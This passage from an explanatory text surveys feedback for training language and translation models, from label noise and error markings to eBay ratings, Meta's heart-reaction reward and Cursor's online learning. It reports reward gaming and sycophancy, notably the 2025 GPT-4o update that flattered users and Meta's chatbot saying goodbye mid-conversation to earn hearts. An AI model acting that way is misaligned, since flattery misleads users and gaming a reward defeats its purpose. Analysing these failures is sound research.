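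A rough calculation shows why noisy labels are worth keeping. If labellers err independently and equally often, 72% agreement means that each is right about 83% of the time. By the earlier formula for randomly reversed choices between nearly equal outputs, such a label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.17)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.44, of an error-free label. A labeller who agrees with researchers only 65% of the time is right about 73% of the time, and each of those labels is worth about 0.2 of an error-free label.

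On the same assumptions, the majority vote of three labellers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher as skilled as each of them 78% of the time, close to the 77% agreement that Stiennon's group measured. The group usually collected only one label per comparison, which is the better choice by this calculation. Three single labels on different comparisons are together worth 1.3 perfect labels, whereas a majority label from three labellers on one comparison is worth about 0.72. The calculation does not cover mistakes that labellers share, such as the preference for copied sentences among Ziegler's labellers, which agreement rates cannot detect.

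### Later comparisons of ratings and rankings

By 2019 many researchers took it for granted that comparisons were better. Riezler complained on Heidelberg University's blog that they made "blanket statements" about this without evidence. Stiennon's group cited a study of dialogue evaluation to support their use of comparisons, but that study was about judging finished systems. They also used seven-point ratings to evaluate news summaries, because the systems' summaries differed so much in length that direct comparison was difficult.

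Today's usual format combines rating and comparison: the labeller gives a number that describes the difference between two responses. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic used an eight-step scale in its early work on assistants, but trained the reward model only on which response was better. Lambert says that developers commonly train on rankings and keep absolute ratings, if they collect them, as additional information.

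Direct comparisons since then have not shown that either ratings or choices are clearly better. In 2023 Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected both for the same responses and found that they implied different preferences about 60% of the time, for people and AI labellers alike. Equal ratings probably explain part of this. They also found that models trained on choices did better than models trained on ratings when judges compared responses, but not when judges rated them. Evaluating a model in the same format used to train it may therefore overstate its quality.

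The closest modern counterpart to the Heidelberg experiment is HelpSteer2-Preference, which NVIDIA researchers released in 2024. They added preferences to a data set that already contained ratings of the same responses, to compare the two on matched data. The best reward model trained on ratings performed about as well as the best one trained on preferences, and training on ratings first and then on preferences gave the best result. This suggests that ratings did clearly better in the Heidelberg experiment because of its small data set and its estimator, but also that RLHF developers gave up useful information when they dropped ratings.

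Evaluators of translation have tried other formats. Hiebl and Gromann (2024) asked ten people with a background in translation to pick the best and the worst from one human and three machine translations, and they most often picked the human translation as best. Picking the best of four outputs, as Ziegler's labellers did, settles three of the six possible pairs. Picking the worst as well raises this to five. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses, and a full ranking of nine settles 36 pairs after one reading of the prompt. These pairs are not independent, since one misreading of the prompt can affect all 36.

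### The cost of labels and the move to batches

Ziegler's summariser used 60,000 choices as feedback, 75 times the 800 ratings used by Heidelberg's translation system, but the ratio falls to about four if we count every student's rating separately. Each choice also required reading a long text and four summaries, while each rating required reading two sentences.

Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours, and much of their own time, on about 65,000 comparisons. Lambert puts the price of a small commercial contract, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, at about $500,000. Buyers expect to throw away much of the early data while they and the supplier sort out the instructions. They may also have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

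Ziegler and colleagues collected choices continuously during training and found that the tight schedule made good labels harder to get. Their system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers and paused training whenever answers fell behind. An error in labelling, reward modelling or policy training could stop all three. The supplier, Scale AI, checked workers by mixing in questions with known answers, but the reward model had often learned from a careless worker's choices before Scale identified the worker. The test questions also used outputs from the original model, so they became easier to distinguish from real questions as the policy changed.

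Ziegler's group therefore recommended collecting labels in batches. Researchers collect labels for one version of the policy, fit the reward model, freeze it while they train the policy, and then collect labels for the new version. This gives them time to check each batch before using it. Stiennon's group adopted this method. To check whether labellers' standards were drifting, they also included comparisons between an unchanging model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches. Labellers' preferences on these comparisons stayed roughly constant.

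Heidelberg's single log is the simplest kind of batch, but it becomes less useful as the policy's outputs diverge from those in the log. Lambert describes preferences on outputs from the current family of models as particularly important for RLHF, and notes that the developers of Llama 2 collected their preference data in 14 stages.

### Marking errors

Another way to save money is to ask for more useful feedback. Marking the wrong words takes about a fifth as long as correcting them, and also gives the training algorithm the locations of the errors.

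*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) found that marking errors took less effort than correcting them but produced lower agreement between annotators. Based on the share of words changed or marked in each sentence, alpha was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. Both kinds of data still improved a translation system. Together with the filtering results, this is evidence against a simple rule that feedback must be reliable before a system can learn from it.

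Corrections had faults too. Annotators left 26% of sentences unmarked in marking mode but only 0.3% unchanged in correction mode, often rewriting sentences that were already good. They also missed errors that did not affect fluency. For example, the system misspelled the program name "cadnano" as "Caboano", and the misspelling remained after correction.

When annotators could choose the method for each sentence, they chose marking 62% of the time. But 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, although marking paid more per hour under their fixed fee of €100. They said they corrected sentences that needed new words or a different word order, neither of which they could mark. Yet their choices on repeated sentences agreed no more than chance would predict (alpha was −0.008).

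The Heidelberg algorithm for learning from markings rewards unmarked words and penalises marked ones. Researchers have since used markings without any training. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) describes a pilot study in which a language model was asked to correct its own translations. The model treated them as correct until it received the markings. It then edited twice as many of the marked words, and human evaluators judged nearly 70% of the edits correct.

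RLHF researchers have also moved towards more detailed feedback. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a summary's problems instead of comparing summaries, since two labellers who disagree about which problem is worse may still agree that both exist. In 2023 Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had annotators mark irrelevant, false and incomplete passages in long answers, and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. Their policy made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences.

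In the same year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. Marking errors suits mathematics well because one wrong step can invalidate a solution, but it is harder to identify which word makes a poem dull.

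### Choosing the kind of feedback automatically

Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained a second model, the regulator, to decide how a translation system should learn from each sentence. It could request a correction or error markings, let the system train on its own translation, or skip the sentence. The regulator's reward was

improvement in quality / (cost of the feedback + 1)

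where the cost was the number of clicks and characters typed. Suppose a correction costs 40 and improves the system by 0.040 points, while a marking costs 5 and improves it by 0.010. The rewards are about 0.0010 and 0.0017, so marking wins although it teaches the system less. Training on its own output costs nothing, so it would win with an improvement of only 0.002. These numbers are made up, but they show how strongly the formula favours cheap feedback.

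In simulations, the regulator learned to mix all the kinds of feedback and was a promising alternative to active learning, which only decides whether to request a full correction. Surprisingly, its strategy resembled a simple rule that ignores the sentence and usually picks the kind of feedback that currently works best, but occasionally tries another. The annotators' inconsistent choices between marking and correcting also suggest that the best kind of feedback is hard to predict from the sentence alone.

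The simulation derived both the feedback and the effort of giving it from reference translations, so it left out reading time, fatigue and mistakes. Measuring the improvement after every update also required reference translations or human assessments, and the formula does not include the effort of producing them.

### Labels from AI models

Since 2022, developers have increasingly avoided the cost of human labels by using a language model to judge outputs. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of collecting human data. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much human data and AI feedback those companies use for their newest models.

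In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether AI labels could replace human labels, using the Reddit summaries that OpenAI had used. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time. For a policy trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred each one half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

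This is good evidence for summaries of short posts, where a language model can check every claim against the text. Judging is harder when the labeller has to know the right answer. In 2024 Sijun Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of responses to difficult questions, one correct and one wrong. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right about 75% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are better evidence of how judging improves with ability than of the quality of AI labels in 2026.

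AI labellers are usually more consistent than people, but their errors are also more alike. Researchers have found that these models tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own text. The biases of ten human labellers may differ and partly cancel out, whereas asking the same model ten times mostly repeats the same bias. Human labels share some of these faults, and Lambert lists preferences for long answers and flattery among the biases that people pass on to models.

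In 2024 Archit Sharma and colleagues pointed out that developers often trained a model on example answers from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then used the stronger GPT-4 to label the trained model's outputs. When the researchers used GPT-4 to write the example answers instead, training on those answers alone did better than the full procedure with AI feedback. Some of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning with AI labels therefore came from switching to a stronger model.

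Developers can also split the labeling between humans and AI. In 2024, Lester James Miranda and colleagues collected human and AI labels for the same 10,000 comparisons and trained a model to predict which comparisons would benefit most from a human label. Reward models trained on the resulting mixture did better than those trained on either kind of label alone. Like Heidelberg's regulator, their system decides when human judgment is worth paying for, but it chooses between human and AI labels rather than among several kinds of feedback from one source.

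## Evidence from systems in use

Customers, unlike students and paid labellers, have not agreed to judge outputs carefully, but there are far more of them and recording their reactions costs almost nothing. In 2018 Kreutzer, then an intern at eBay, tested whether a translation system could learn from such reactions. Companies have since used thumbs-up buttons, heart emojis and accepted code suggestions to train language models.

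### Star ratings on eBay

eBay translates product titles for foreign shoppers. Shoppers on its Spanish site who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and five stars, with a request to rate the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, had about 148,000 of these ratings for 69,412 titles. They averaged the ratings for each title and used them to adapt an English–Spanish system whose training data contained no product titles.

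| Training | BLEU on new titles |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as reward | 28.19 |
| Star ratings as reward, shuffled among the titles | 28.19 |
| Star ratings as reward, with a reward estimator | 28.41 |
| All logged translations treated as references | 34.47 |
| Only translations averaging five stars treated as references | 34.35 |
| Random selection of the same size treated as references | 34.16 |

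Replacing each translation's star rating with another title's rating made no difference, so the system learned nothing useful from the ratings. The algorithms could learn from informative feedback, since they gained 1.8 and 2.7 points with BLEU as simulated feedback. The last three rows show large gains, but the differences between them are not significant. The new system improved by imitating the logged translations, which came from eBay's production system, regardless of how customers rated them.

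To find out what was wrong with the ratings, the researchers had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the titles again. The annotators' average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). The annotators also hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12 on the same scale as alpha. This kind of kappa overstates the disagreement because it treats a 4 and a 5 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5.

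Three other annotators checked 2,000 customer ratings and accepted 42% of them, mostly the high ones. That sample was balanced across star ratings, whereas half the titles in the log had five stars, so the annotators would probably have accepted a larger share of the whole log. But the low ratings, which should have shown the system what to avoid, were unreliable.

Customers had no instructions on what the stars meant. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some were rating the picture, the product or the purchase instead of the translation, and they could not rule out malicious ratings. In one case, customers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds one star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. The customers' low rating may have been justified, because the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the variety name "Purple King" to the end of the title.

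Fitting a reward estimator to the star ratings did not make them a useful training signal. The estimator's predictions correlated at only 0.12 with held-out ratings, compared with 0.88 for an estimator fitted to BLEU. Training against the star-based estimator raised the estimated reward but not BLEU, because the estimator greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

### Searches as feedback

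eBay also had a less direct signal. When a shopper enters a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and shows their titles in Spanish. The researchers collected 164,065 cases in which a shopper clicked on one of these titles, after discarding 85% of the original data to limit errors from query translation and search.

The click showed the shopper's interest in the product, and the query showed which words the shopper would have used for it. One shopper searched for *candado bicicleta*, a bicycle lock. The title contained *bicicleta*, but instead of *candado* it had *cerradura*, which usually means a door lock. Since the title contained one of the two query words, it scored 0.5.

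The training algorithm rewarded each word that matched the query or came close to it. It also kept training on the logged translations as references, because otherwise the system would have learned to produce only query words.

| System | BLEU | Query words found in titles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Logged translations | (not reported) | 65.3% |
| Trained on logged translations | 34.39 | 63.2% |
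| Trained on logged translations, with the search reward | 34.52 | 68.1% |

The system gained 6 BLEU points in total, but nearly all of that came from imitating the production system. The search reward added only 0.13, although the paper presents the result as a success for implicit feedback. The reward had a clearer effect on the use of shoppers' own words, which rose by almost five percentage points and exceeded the level in the logged translations. The number of edits needed to match the reference also fell, by about one per hundred words.

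The reward had side effects. For a set of make-up brushes, the system learned the shoppers' word *brochas*, but translated "foundation" as *fundación*, which means a charitable institution. In a title for men's and women's shoe boxes, it omitted the reference to women. There was no live test, so it is not known whether shoppers found what they wanted more often.

Queries have another advantage over star ratings, which applied only to translations that customers had seen. A program can use a shopper's recorded query to score translations that the shopper never saw, without the shopper rating anything.

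### Learning from a log of best guesses

Companies avoid showing customers inferior translations, so for each sentence the system shows only the translation to which it assigns the highest probability. Developers who train a new system on the logged feedback therefore have feedback only on the old system's choices.

If the old system had sampled its translations, they could have used a standard correction called inverse propensity scoring. Suppose the system showed translation A 90% of the time and translation B 10% of the time. In 1,000 views, B would collect about 100 scores. To estimate the average score of a system that always shows B, the method multiplies each of those scores by 10, because B was shown a tenth of the time, then adds them up and divides by 1,000. In general, it multiplies each score by the new system's probability of showing that translation and divides by the old system's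 probability of showing it.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, explain why this does not work for a commercial log. The old system showed A every time and B never, so there are no scores for B to multiply. The old system's probability for A was 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. What remains is the objective

V = (1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> δ<sub>t</sub> π(y<sub>t</sub>|x<sub>t</sub>)

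where δ<sub>t</sub> is the score, from 0 to 1, of the logged translation y<sub>t</sub>, and π is the new system's probability for it. No score is negative, so V rises with the probability of any logged translation that scored above zero, however bad it was. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that V is highest when all these translations have a probability of 1. The new system would then be a copy of the old one, mistakes included.

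Suppose a log contains a good translation of one sentence, scored 0.9, and a bad translation of another, scored 0.1. The table shows two objectives for different probabilities.

| Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Naive objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
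| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

Making the bad translation certain improves the naive objective from 0.25 to 0.275, and making it rare reduces the objective to 0.23. The two translations belong to different sentences, so one can become more likely without the other becoming less likely.

Reweighting makes them compete by dividing by the total probability of the logged translations:

V<sub>R</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> δ<sub>t</sub> π(y<sub>t</sub>|x<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>t</sub> π(y<sub>t</sub>|x<sub>t</sub>)

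This is the average score in the log, with each translation weighted by its probability under the new system. Translations that score below this average lower it, so training makes them less likely, much as it would with a baseline.

The weakness of this repair is that the reweighted objective depends only on the relative probabilities of the logged translations. In the last row, it reaches its maximum of 0.90 even though the good translation has a probability of only 1%. If the log contained a third translation with a score of 0.8, the objective would be highest when that translation's probability was zero too, although it is nearly as good as the best. Developers can stop training before this happens, but they cannot control where the probability taken from a bad translation goes, and it may go to a worse one that no customer has scored.

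A reward estimator predicts scores for translations outside the log. When the log contains a score, the algorithm uses it to correct the prediction. For example, if the estimator predicts 0.6 and the customer gave 0.1, the correction is −0.5. An alternative with a predicted score of 0.8 becomes more likely, even though nobody has rated it.

Lawrence and colleagues used BLEU to simulate feedback on 122,000 sentences from talks. Reweighting alone gained 0.67 BLEU points and their best estimator method gained 2.02, compared with 2.82 for training on reference translations. Using a log of sampled translations raised the gain only slightly, from 2.02 to 2.09. The researchers suggest that varied inputs provide some of the missing exploration, because the system translates the same word differently in different sentences.

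That is plausible for their system, which had only 12 adjustable weights, all shared by every sentence. It is less certain for neural networks. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a similar simulation on news with a neural system, reweighting within small batches gave no improvement, and adding an estimator gave a gain of 0.65 points.

### Human feedback on parts of a query

*Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* tests these methods with people. The parser answers questions about OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain. A user who asks how many hotels there are in Paris cannot easily check the answer, since the database lists 951. But the user can check whether the system looked for hotels, looked in Paris and tried to count them.

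A program turned each database query into a few statements, and nine recruited users marked each statement right or wrong. They judged 995 queries, with one user per query, and took an average of 16.4 seconds on each. They marked 531 queries as entirely correct. The program then traced each judgment back to the matching part of the query, so the parser could also learn from the correct parts of a faulty query.

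The parser started with an F-score of 57.45 for its answers. The table shows the gains from the human log and from a larger log with simulated feedback.

| Training | Human feedback, 995 queries | Simulated feedback, 22,765 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct queries treated as references | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| One score per query | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| One score per query, reweighted | +0.56 | +5.46 |
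| Scores for parts | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Scores for parts, reweighted | +0.99 | +6.96 |

In both logs, scoring the parts of a query separately worked better than giving the whole query one score. Most of the corrected errors involved the wrong database label. For "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", for example, the parser had originally searched for retail land but learned to search for florists. With human feedback, the best method made a small but significant gain of one point. With simulated feedback, treating the fully correct queries as references achieved most of the best method's gain.

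Reweighting was harder to apply here because a neural network would have to process the whole log for every update. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* instead recalculates the total probability four times per pass through the data and treats it as a constant in between. This makes training feasible, but the paper acknowledges that the method loses its formal justification. Dividing by a constant scales every update equally, so reweighting no longer lowers the probability of badly rated queries. The extra gains in the simulation may therefore come partly from better step sizes.

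The nine users had agreed to fill in forms, but a customer who asks a phone for the nearest florist might not spend 16 seconds checking the query the phone generates.

### The Heidelberg researchers' advice

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) turned this experience into advice for developers. They consider it too risky to update a live system directly on its users' feedback, which may be malicious or unrepresentative. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. They recommend learning from logs instead.

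They recommend reweighting or early stopping, along with a baseline or a reward estimator, to keep bad outputs in the log from becoming more likely. They warn that real feedback may be too noisy to learn from at all, as eBay's star ratings were.

Interface design also affects what users express and therefore what the system learns. The researchers considered reward estimators promising, but thought that nobody had yet measured how much bias they add or how much noise they remove. Stiennon and colleagues had by then measured over-optimisation for a reward model, but their model was fitted to the choices of paid labellers.

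### Single labels and chat logs

Chatbot users can click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they seldom compare two answers to the same question. Preference methods such as DPO cannot use a single rating directly. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published an alternative, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It requires only a good or bad label for each output.

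KTO measures how much more likely an output has become since the start of training and compares this with the average change for the model's outputs. It raises outputs labelled good above that average and lowers outputs labelled bad below it. Unlike the naive objective for logs, it actively discourages bad outputs. Making everything in the log more likely does not help, because the average rises too.

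Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat preference methods for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also worked with very unequal numbers of good and bad labels, which is useful if most users click only when annoyed. But they obtained most of their labels by splitting existing comparisons into one good and one bad output. Their results show that an algorithm can learn from single labels, but they don't establish whether the labels users click are accurate.

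Users also give explicit feedback in words, such as a correction or a rephrased request. In 2024 Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend found such feedback in up to 30% of the conversations they annotated by hand. They extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations and reported promising results from training on them.

In 2025 Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi studied user feedback in two public collections of chats. Using the content of that feedback improved answers to short, carefully written test questions, but not to longer and more complex ones. One difficulty is that a user who complains may have asked an unclear question, and the first answer may have been reasonable.

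### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

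OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

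A small change in the weight of a signal can make training start to favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs-up. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.05 lower than the honest one's. At a weight of 0.5, it is 0.05 higher.

These numbers are made up. In its account, OpenAI does not say how many clicks it used or how much weight it gave them, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change. The clicks probably contributed, but it is unclear how much.

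OpenAI had more evidence before the release than the eBay researchers did. It had tried the new version on a small group of users in an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions and compares their behaviour. The users seemed to like it, and the automatic tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. Its release checks did not include a test for flattery, and it has since added one.

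ChatGPT's users probably clicked on what they liked, and the model learned to provide it, much as Ziegler's summariser learned to copy. The A/B test could not reveal the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the update rewarded. eBay's failure was different, because its system learned nothing from the star ratings.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to use in training because a user who leaves after a month may have seen hundreds of answers, and nobody knows which of them made the user leave.

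### Heart emojis at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested different weights for a user signal, the heart emoji or "Love" reaction that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. They chose it partly because people who used it were more likely to be active a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of messages receive this reaction.

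Meta fitted a reward model to a million messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart from a user, to predict which messages would get hearts. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users who leave no heart are probably not dissatisfied. Even so, when Meta tested ten versions of the chatbot on users, the reward model's average scores for those versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts.

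The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts per message | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
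| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual conversation. According to the introduction, the method maintained helpfulness. That is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score, although the score came from a reward model and not from people.

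Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight therefore sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation, or several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes explain little of the increase. If the share of messages containing "bye" rises by about 2 percentage points, and each of those messages is twice as likely to get a heart, the overall rate rises by about 2%, not 28%. But shorter conversations could also raise the rate. If users give one heart per conversation and the average conversation shrinks from ten messages to eight, hearts per message rise by 25% with no change in how happy users are.

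The gain at the lower weight is also uncertain. Hearts are rare, at about 1 per 1,000 messages, and Han and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that corresponds to an increase of between 1% and 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because their calculation treats every prompt as independent, but they assigned whole users to each version and some people use hearts far more than others. The 28% gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

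An A/B test of this size is strong evidence that a change in the model changed what users did, because the groups should otherwise be alike, but it does not show why. A heart can mean that an answer was correct or kind, or that the user was saying goodbye. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

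### Accepted code suggestions

Programmers who use a code editor with AI completion give feedback as they work, without meaning to. The editor suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. Accepting a suggestion affects the programmer's work, so politeness is less of a reason to accept one than to click a heart icon.

GitHub found that this signal can mislead too. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions. A tool that suggested only closing brackets would have an excellent acceptance rate but save programmers almost no work. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code, and reports a 20% increase for its newer model. The new measure excludes code that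 programmers accept and soon delete, but still includes code with errors they have not yet noticed.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its completion model, Tab, on users' live reactions. Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

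If both percentages are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The improvement was fewer unwanted interruptions. A model can achieve this partly by withholding suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. Suppose it gets 7 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 3 for a rejected one and gets nothing for making no suggestion. Its expected score is then highest if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 30%.

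Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model version and collect the data for the next training step. The feedback therefore applies to outputs of the current model or one very close to it, which avoids much of the problem of learning from an old system's logs. According to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, the company extended the method in March 2026 to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Each Composer cycle takes about five hours and includes a quality check before release.

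This is close to the live updating that the Heidelberg researchers advised against, except that it includes a pause for testing. It is easier to justify for code completion than for a chatbot like Tay, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion and the public never sees it. Composer's mistakes may do more damage, since an agent can change many files before anyone checks its work.

Even fast feedback does not show what reward an unseen suggestion would have received. A programmer who accepts ten lines of code has judged them better than typing the code by hand, but may have preferred a three-line version that never appeared. To find out, Cursor would have to show different suggestions to different programmers in similar situations, including some that its model does not rank highest. Such exploration does less harm in code completion than in translation, because the programmer can ignore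 a poor suggestion and keep typing.
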